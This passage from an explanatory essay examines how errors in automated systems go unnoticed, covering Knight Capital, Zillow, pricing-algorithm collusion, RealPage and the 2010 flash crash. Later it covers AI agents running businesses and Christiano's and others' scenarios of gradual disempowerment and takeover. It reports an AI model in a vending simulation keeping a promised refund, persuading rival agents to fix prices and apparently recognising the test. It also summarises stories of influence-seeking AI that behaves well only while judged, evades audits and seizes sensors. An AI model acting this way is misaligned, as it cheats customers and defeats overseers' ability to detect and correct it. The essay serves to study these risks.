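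The organisational causes of delay apply much more directly to AI systems. Whatever software it uses, an agency can ignore legal advice, drop a check because it lacks staff, or count savings instead of correct decisions. A learned model can also repeat an earlier system's errors if it is trained on that system's records. If HMRC trained a model on records from the first rollout, the data would label as ineligible both families that had emigrated and any families in Britain that had failed to answer HMRC's letters. The model might then learn to pick out people who don't answer letters.

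## Errors in automated trading, pricing and buying

In the public-sector cases, errors were found later because the people who bore the losses had no power to stop the program. In markets, the firm that runs the program sometimes bears the loss itself, and a firm that loses $10 million a minute will notice on its own. But if customers or other investors bear the loss, the firm's accounts may show only a profitable year.

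### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in a program that followed fixed rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of it, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares they wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

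In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. It reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the technician's work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

| New York time, 1 August | What happened |
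|---|---|
| From 8:01 | An internal system emailed staff an error message, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such messages |
| 9:30 | The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares |
| Soon after 9:30 | Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not tell where it came from |
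| Before about 10:15 | Engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those run Power Peg too |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders |

The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The detection delay was 45 minutes at most, far shorter than in any of the public cases, but the program could do enormous damage in that time. Knight's staff saw almost at once that something was wrong. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it and the monitoring screen did not display it. The positions grew by an average of about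 $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It later agreed to a $12 million settlement in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. By then, investors had rescued Knight with $400 million and it had merged with a rival.

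### Zillow's overpriced homes

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It set its offers using machine-learning models and the advice of pricing staff. In early 2021 it began using its website's automated valuation as an initial offer in some places, with no pricing expert involved at that stage.

The business depended on predicting what a home would sell for three to six months later, so Zillow had to wait that long to find out whether it had paid too much. It aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76 per cent, largely because it had underestimated how fast house prices would rise.

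According to a shareholder lawsuit, Zillow then made the opposite error. It was behind on its target for home purchases, so from about June to August managers added an average of 4 to 8 per cent to the offers its models and analysts recommended. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out these claims, which are allegations, not findings. A 2024 order in the same case, reprinted by Zillow Group (2026) in its petition to the Supreme Court, describes increases of up to 7 per cent and says that purchases more than doubled in a quarter, which Zillow credited to better models and strong demand. If the allegations are true, Zillow's managers caused much of the loss that the company later attributed to forecasting.

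From July to September 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). A sale could show whether Zillow had priced a home correctly, but it was buying about three homes for each one it sold. In mid-October it stopped making new offers and blamed a shortage of building workers. Two weeks later, Fortune (2021) reported, Zillow said it was closing its home-buying business because its forecasts were inaccurate. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 homes it then held.

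A buyer whose forecasts are right on average can still lose money, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow values 100 identical homes, each worth $400,000. It offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half. If only the owners with high offers accept, Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys, although its average offer was correct. On its call with investors, Zillow Group said that only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it, so this effect could have been large.

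Detecting the problem took about five months from the first raised offers. Zillow's revenue would have been a poor guide, because it rose from $3.3 billion in 2020 to $8.1 billion in 2021, helped by the sale of thousands of homes, while the company lost $528 million, according to Fortune (2022). Comparing listing prices with purchase prices was more informative, and outsiders could do it. Two days before the closure, the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid.

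### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Knight and Zillow had a strong reason to stop because they were losing their own money, but the owner of a pricing program that overcharges customers has no such reason. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is higher than competing firms would charge. Agreeing to fix such prices is illegal in most countries, but pricing programs may reach them without any agreement.

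Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products, and each leaves its prices to a program that uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program observes the recent prices of both firms, which make up the current state *s*. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much profit it will make in the long run if it charges price *a* in that state. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

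*Q*<sub>new</sub>(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*)*Q*<sub>old</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit from that round, and the last term is the best estimate available in the next state, *s*′. The learning rate *α* determines how much a new result counts, and *δ* makes future profit worth a little less than profit now. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the round earns 1.2 and the best estimate in the next state is 21. With *α* at 0.15 and *δ* at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (1.2 + 0.95 × 21), or about 20.2. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often as it learns.

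Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. In a typical two-firm setting, they gained about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. With four firms, they still gained more than half.

The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival might earn 14 once, then 6 in each of three rounds of low prices. It gains 4 and then loses 12, which leaves it 8 worse off than if it had kept its price high. Nobody programmed this strategy, and the programs could not communicate.

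### The same result in share trading

Investors with better information can also profit by competing less. If several of them learn that a share is underpriced, they earn more together when each buys less, because heavy buying pushes the price up. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced these investors with Q-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, at the expense of other investors. Prices also reflected less of the programs' information.

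Dou and colleagues found two ways in which trading programs collude. One, which they call collusion through "artificial intelligence", occurs when there is little random trading, so the price shows fairly clearly whether all the programs have been cautious. If the price reacts strongly to news, the programs all trade aggressively for a while, which works as a punishment.

When random trading makes prices hard to interpret, the programs still become cautious, but through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 6. A program that averages 2 on its first few aggressive trades will switch to caution, and may never trade aggressively often enough to correct its estimate. A program that averages 18 will carry on until its estimate falls to about 10. Programs are therefore more likely to keep an estimate that is too low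 than one that is too high. A lender has much the same problem if it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Investors on the other side of these trades lose money whether or not the programs' behavior counts as collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown argues that there can be no collusion without an agreement or intent. His objection to the word has some merit, especially for the second mechanism, in which no program punishes another. Calvano and colleagues also reserve the term for high prices that a scheme of reward and punishment sustains.

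### Whether it happens outside simulations

The main weakness of this research is that real firms may not use such programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is common in pricing, and cites work in which the high prices disappear if the programs experiment enough. A study cited by Calvano and colleagues found that a third of the sellers of popular items on Amazon already automated their prices in 2015, but many of their programs may just follow fixed rules. In a survey cited by *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27 per cent of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms were self-learning.

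The programs also learn slowly. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years at one price change a day, but less than a year at one a minute. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study in which collusion broke down when the trained programs moved to a different market.

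Large language models may not need this training. In a 2024 experiment, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. Within a few hundred rounds, it was setting prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to its instructions affected how high those prices were.

The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study which found that pricing software raised margins only where a station had competitors nearby. If the software only helped stations predict demand, those without local rivals should have benefited too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, though the researchers had to infer which stations used it from how their prices behaved.

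Regulators may find it hard to prove collusion from a pricing program's behaviour. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses how programs can reach high prices without ever threatening to punish a price cut. A test that looks for punishment would miss such cases.

### RealPage and the rent that nobody saw

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large US landlords. It had done so for well over a decade before the news organisation ProPublica investigated it in October 2022 and tenants began to sue. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Unlike the programs in Calvano's simulation, this software had information from competitors, so prosecutors could argue that the landlords had an unlawful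 agreement to share it.

RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 it agreed to settle the government's case without a fine or an admission of liability. It may not use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept an outside monitor. Separately, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay tenants over $141 million. Because the government's case settled, no court decided whether the software had raised rents unlawfully. White House economists had estimated in December 2024 that the software cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month.

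A landlord could have tested such software carefully and concluded that it worked. Suppose two landlords each let 100 flats at a competitive rent of $1,500. The software recommends $1,650, and at that rent each lets 95.

| Per month | Rent of $1,500 | Rent of $1,650 |
|---|---|---|
| Flats let by each landlord | 100 | 95 |
| Income of each landlord | $150,000 | $156,750 |
| Extra rent paid by all tenants | – | $28,500 |
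| Flats left empty in total | 0 | 10 |

Each landlord earns 4.5 per cent more, so monitoring its income would never trigger an alarm. The tenants pay $28,500 a month more, but they can't tell that anything has gone wrong because they don't know what the rent would otherwise have been. By contrast, a family that received a false benefit debt had a letter it could dispute.

Whether this counts as an error depends on whose purpose the program is meant to serve. It did what the landlord wanted, but if the landlord had only wanted to fill its flats at the market rent, higher income would have been a poor measure of success.

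### The crash of 6 May 2010

A program can also harm people who have no dealings with its owner. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

The official account, by the SEC and the regulator of futures markets, begins with an investment fund that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. At 2:32 p.m. the fund started to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of 500 large companies. It used a program with one fixed rule, which was to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

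The fund presumably expected high trading volume to mean many willing buyers. But high-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume without adding lasting demand. If this reselling raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would sell 2,700 contracts in the next minute instead of 900. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

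Other firms' programs then paused because prices were moving so strangely, which left some shares with almost no buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before, some at a cent a share. The futures exchange disputed that the fund had caused the crash, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market that day with fake orders. The programs involved mostly seem to have worked as designed. The fund had no reason to test what its rule would do when many other programs reacted to it.

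### When firms rely on similar models

Programs that react in the same way can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose ten funds each sell once prices have fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers prices by another 1 percentage point. If the first fund sells after a 3 per cent fall, the second after 6 per cent, the third after 9 per cent and so on, a 3 per cent fall triggers one sale and prices end 4 per cent down. If all ten use a model that sells at 3 per cent, the same fall triggers ten sales and prices end 13 per cent down. Each fund's model might look sensible in a test on past data, because selling early would have avoided losses, but as with correlated errors in a benefits office, the average performance of each model is a poor guide to the worst day.

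In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on the same few AI models or suppliers, a shared weakness could lead them to misjudge risks together, or to trade in the same direction during a crisis. It also worried that a trading model might learn to make market turmoil more likely because turmoil is profitable. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring firms' dependence on the same AI models and suppliers, and lacked good data. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed around AI.

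None of these warnings identified a crash that shared AI models had already caused. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The share from outside suppliers probably matters more for correlated mistakes than the share that is fully autonomous, because even when people make the decisions, advice from the same model can lead them to make the same trade.

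### What circuit breakers can stop

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. On 6 May 2010, one at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds because a further sale would have moved the price too much. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the futures price began to recover. The breakers for the whole stock market did not trigger because the market had not fallen by 10 per cent, the lowest threshold.

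US regulators have since lowered that threshold. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The 15-minute halts do not apply late in the afternoon. A separate rule sets a range around each share's average price over the last five minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for large companies. Shares cannot trade outside that range, and if a share's price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for at least five minutes.

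A pause helps most when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily missing. It gives people time to check the news, cancel mistaken orders and switch off faulty programs. If every firm restarts the same model and its forecasts haven't changed, the selling will probably resume. In March 2020, when investors had good reason to fear the pandemic, the 7 per cent circuit breaker halted US trading on four days, and prices kept falling after some of the halts.

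Circuit breakers can also cause selling. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to do so before the breaker closed the market. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities suspended the breaker.

Circuit breakers respond only to price movements, so they miss errors that leave prices fairly steady. Knight made unwanted trades in 154 stocks, but the SEC counted only 37 in which the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight did more than half of the trading. A breaker set at 10 per cent could have missed most of the 154. No breaker would have caught Zillow's overpriced offers or a rent that stayed 10 per cent too high for years.

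### AI agents that run a business

Companies have begun to test whether AI agents can be trusted with money. Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, in a trial held jointly with the testing company Andon Labs. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop's assets fell from $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sell online for $15. It also gave Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers.

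Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models and better tools had mostly ended the weeks of losses. It had also added a second agent as a manager, which cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents used the same kind of model, so the manager may have shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please people. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and it lost more than $1,000.

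These losses were easy to see because they fell on the shop. Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the best earlier result. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded the agents running them to fix prices. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have concluded that this was the best model yet. Andon Labs noted signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers.

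Agents that buy on people's behalf can also affect a whole market. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published a simulated marketplace in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. If real shoppers relied on such agents, businesses would have good reason to spend money on speed instead of quality. Each shopper would lose only a little on each purchase, and might never learn that a better offer had arrived a few seconds later.

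## How many small errors can add up to a large failure

A shopper whose AI agent takes slightly worse offers can afford the loss, as long as somebody notices and corrects the fault before the losses mount up. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made this idea exact by defining a situation as low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that people care only about a system's average performance over a long time. If the system makes mistakes in such a situation, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before the mistakes do much damage.

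Christiano proposed the condition to simplify a research problem and doesn't claim that the world satisfies it. It is still a useful test for anyone who wants to delegate decisions, because it states what must be true for small errors to stay small.

### The low-stakes bound

Let *ρ* be the stake, the most that one wrong decision can cost compared with the right one. Let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. A fault that retraining corrects can then cost at most

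loss ≤ *ρk*

Suppose a correct benefit decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 19, so the stake is 20. A program makes 20,000 decisions a week. If the office retrains it every four weeks, *k* is 80,000 and a fault can cause a loss of at most 1.6 million. If it retrains every 26 weeks, the limit is 10.4 million. These limits assume that every decision is wrong. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the losses would be a twentieth as large.

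The stake has to include any lasting harm that later good decisions cannot repair, such as an eviction.

The stakes can be high even when each decision is small. Knight Capital's trading program made 4 million unwanted trades before its staff could stop it. The company lost an average of only about $115 on each trade, but about $460 million in total.

New faults can appear as the world changes, so Christiano also describes a bound for the long run. He compares the system with one that always tries to do what people want. Over *T* decisions, the extra loss should grow no faster than

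*ρk*√*T*

With 100 times as many decisions, this bound on the total loss is only 10 times as high, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians have proved results of this form for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, the models behind modern AI, but says he can't prove it.

### What retraining cannot correct

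Retraining helps only if people can recognise bad results. In arguing for the long-run bound, Christiano assumes that developers know exactly how good each output was, but he concedes that they cannot know this because the evidence may not arrive for years. A lender that retrains its program every night on the loans it approved will soon correct a tendency to approve bad borrowers, but may never correct a tendency to refuse good ones, because those errors never appear in its data. The loss from such errors can keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions.

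A small error that always goes in the same direction is particularly hard to detect. Suppose each of a million decisions gains or loses the public £1 at random. The gains and losses mostly cancel, typically leaving a net gain or loss of about £1,000. If each decision also loses the public an extra penny, those pennies add up to £10,000. Yet an auditor would need to check about 40,000 decisions before the penny stood out clearly from the random gains and losses.

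Christiano points out that a situation could be very dangerous even if every decision were low-stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand the steps, because people would have time to react but might not know they needed to.

### Easy measures in a whole society

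Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described such a decline. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, because a program can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes every week but cannot easily count those it has prevented. Christiano expects AI to make measurable goals much easier to achieve, while progress on goals that are hard to measure falls behind.

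In the essay, companies, investors, police forces and legislatures come to rely on such systems. Companies at first profit by serving customers well, but eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police make people feel safer by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors grow richer on paper, while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. Legislation seems to address real problems. The figures look good throughout because the systems optimize them, much as a benefits office could record more debts while its decisions got worse.

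People notice many of these problems, and for a while they solve them by choosing better measures or banning particular abuses. As society grows more complicated, this becomes too difficult, so they automate it as well and judge the results by yet another measure.

Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and the trend would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down to reverse the trend would quickly fall behind others in wealth and military power.

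The second half of the essay describes a sudden collapse. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence, since a system that wants influence has reason to perform well while people are judging it. Such systems would make themselves useful as long as people could replace them. But once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they would have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then start a chain of failures. Christiano also worries that if people dealt promptly with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

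### Judging the machines by results

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a similar decline in more detail. AI systems run factories, shipping and construction, choose investments, design weapons and help the military decide what to buy. Before long, people can no longer judge a factory design or an argument for an investment directly, so they judge by results, such as whether a product sells, an account balance rises, or a city survives in a war game.

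At first, people discover the errors and correct them. When a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, people start penalising gains that later turn out to be fraudulent. When a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist, people replace the false accounts with corrected ones. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its communications and make everything seem fine, so people start checking the city by satellite.

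These repairs are sensible and work for any error that somebody eventually discovers. But they teach the systems to avoid ever being caught, which is slightly different from avoiding harm. The difference matters little while people understand what the systems are doing. Later, machines build the sensors and run the audits, and people can find out whether a factory makes goods or weapons only by asking another AI system. In the end, every report still looks perfect while the machines take over the sensors and kill or disempower the people who might intervene.

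For part of the story, people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People are also getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and have no clear picture of what harm the machines are doing, so they carry on.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason people might understand so little. Someone who puts an AI system to work today often has to understand the job quite well, but AI may take over that part of the work too.

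Christiano did not write the 2021 story as a forecast. Compared with what he expected, he made the technical problem somewhat harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse. He doubted that society would be as united as it is in the story, and thought AI would probably cause chaos much earlier through widespread fraud and theft. The story takes place over roughly three years of rapid change. He considered a much slower version significantly less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

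### When institutions stop needing people

Christiano's stories involve AI systems that pursue something other than what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if each system did the job its owner gave it.

The argument begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

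Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to let AI systems choose suppliers, investments and new hires. Governments would use them to run services, police the population, and draft and interpret laws. AI systems would also produce much of the culture that shapes what people want. Many of these changes could bring benefits, such as faster growth, less crime and more efficient public services.

Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 while the share paid to workers falls from 60 to 25 per cent. Their pay rises from 60 to 75, so they are 25 per cent better off, but they have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. In a more extreme case they describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

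Reversal becomes harder because people lose the means to demand it. Workers gain little by striking at a company that doesn't need them. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that depend on oil revenue. Skills may also disappear, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in training for jobs they expect AI to take over. An agency can keep a few experienced adjudicators in case its program fails, but a country that has stopped training people for such work would need years to rebuild that expertise.

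Christiano gave two more reasons in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. People may have no comparably efficient way to do the work without the AI systems. They may also be unsure whether things are going well until the systems are powerful enough to prevent a change of course. He compared them to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who cannot find out whom to hold responsible.

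### The pressure to drop slow checks

A slow decline should give people time to examine each step before they take the next. But an organisation that stops to examine its AI system's proposals may lose out to one that doesn't. In an earlier interview, Christiano told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the problem might be about a third as large without competitive pressure.

His example is an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up whatever benefits depend on reasoning they don't understand. A laboratory could study the argument for years if it had no rivals, but competition may make it feel that it has to decide now.

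Suppose two firms each earn 10 while their staff check an AI system's decisions. A firm that drops the check can act faster, so it takes business worth 4 from a rival that keeps checking, but it loses 2 to mistakes its staff would have caught.

| The firm's earnings | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | 10 | 6 |
| Firm drops the check | 12 | 8 |

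The firm earns 2 more by dropping the check, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both drop it and each earns 8 instead of 10. If either firm then brings the check back alone, its earnings fall to 6.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. If unchecked mistakes cost the firm 5 instead of 2, it would earn 9 if it alone dropped the check and 5 if both firms did. Whatever the other firm did, it would earn more by keeping the check. The pressure is therefore strongest when the firm gains from speed but customers or the public pay for most of the mistakes.

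Armed forces face a severe version of this problem because a slow decision can lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders may see refusing to adopt a superior AI system as irresponsible, and that human oversight becomes impractical as operations grow more complex. The paper suggests that each country could insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. The firms above have the same interest in each other's checks, because a firm that keeps its checks earns 10 if its rival also keeps them, but only 6 if its rival drops them. But to verify that a country was complying, an inspector would have to establish that a person had really made a decision, which is difficult even in a benefits office.

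Kulveit and colleagues propose legally requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind others.

### Would people correct the course?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline portray the public as much too passive. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people who lose from a new technology often organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, the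 United States and China to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, so he thinks a single worldwide loss of control is unlikely.

Jedlička is right that any realistic account has to include resistance. Christiano's 2019 essay includes it, although he expects popular movements for reform to be poorly directed. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

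The public-sector failures give some support to both sides. Courts, journalists and politicians helped to end Robodebt and the Dutch childcare recoveries, but only after years of harm. Lawyers could also read the rules and show what was wrong with them, an advantage that people in Christiano's later story lack.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and public opinion can corrupt one another as well as keep one another in check, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing both laws and public attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but people then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

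AI systems may be able to monitor other AI systems, however fast and numerous they become. Christiano proposed that a person oversee an AI system's further training with the help of several copies of that system. A monitor is less useful if it has the same blind spots as the system it watches. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 decisions. If the monitor independently misses 1 in 100 of those errors, 1 decision in 10,000 contains a serious error that goes unnoticed. If it learned from the same flawed data and misses half of them, the figure is 1 in 200. In the 2021 story, automated monitors work well for years, but they improve only when people think of new ways to check, and eventually people cannot do that fast enough to keep up.

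Christiano's sudden collapse requires many systems to fail together, which a sceptic may also doubt. But the systems would not have to plan it. Those that learn from similar data or pursue similar measures can share a fault, just as pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require the systems to fail together. In it, people everywhere hand over decisions because doing so saves money or helps them compete. These common incentives make the start of the scenario more plausible, but governments could slow the process by improving them.

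The claim that the loss would be permanent needs further support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules and take authority back. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and a rising number of automated decisions is not enough to show either.

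### Observation and conjecture

The individual mechanisms have occurred in real organisations, which have pursued bad measures, relied on outputs that nobody checked properly, and carried on because stopping was awkward or expensive. The later stages of the arguments are conjecture. Nobody has observed an economy that no longer needs workers, or a government whose automated agencies ignore its orders. Christiano told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI made humanity's future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. This personal estimate covered many ways AI systems might pursue the wrong goals, so it is not the probability of any one scenario.

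Researchers have begun to look for early signs that people are losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant to see whether the assistant might distort what users believe, value or do. The paper predicts that people will compete first against teams of people and AI assistants, and only later against AI systems that work on their own.

If teams that pair people with an AI assistant outcompete people working alone, even when their members rely too heavily on the assistant, important work could drift away from human values while a person still seems to be in charge. Conversation records cannot show whether such teams win more business or whether their work is changing the economy.

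Kulveit and colleagues fear that labour's share of GDP will fall, but the data they cite do not yet show this. In the US, it had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They want researchers to track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also propose measuring how well elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence policy. A large rise in unsupervised spending by AI systems, together with a fall in labour's share, would be much better evidence for their argument than the number of organisations that use AI.

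## What human review catches and what it misses

When a firm drops its human checks to keep up with a rival, the harm depends on how many mistakes those checks were catching. Governments often require such checks without asking anyone to count the mistakes they catch.

### What a person can add

Human reviewers can catch a program's errors by checking data the program did not receive. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, staff caught wrong matches because they could check payroll tax records. If they had only reread the travel data the program used, they would have seen only that a return flight was missing.

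Someone who handles many cases can also report a problem before any claimant wins an appeal. A caseworker who sees five odd refusals in a week, all for people paid every four weeks, may suspect a common cause. A person can also give reasons that an applicant can answer. If a woman learns that her claim was refused because her tenancy agreement had expired, she can send the new one, but she can do little with a risk score of 0.71.

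Some evidence suggests that officials are good at catching a model's errors. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a statistical model to score calls to its child welfare hotline, and its staff decide which families to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of these workers. In one, workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The other found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 20 per cent for the algorithm alone and 9 per cent when workers applied their judgement.

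### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from a faulty algorithm.

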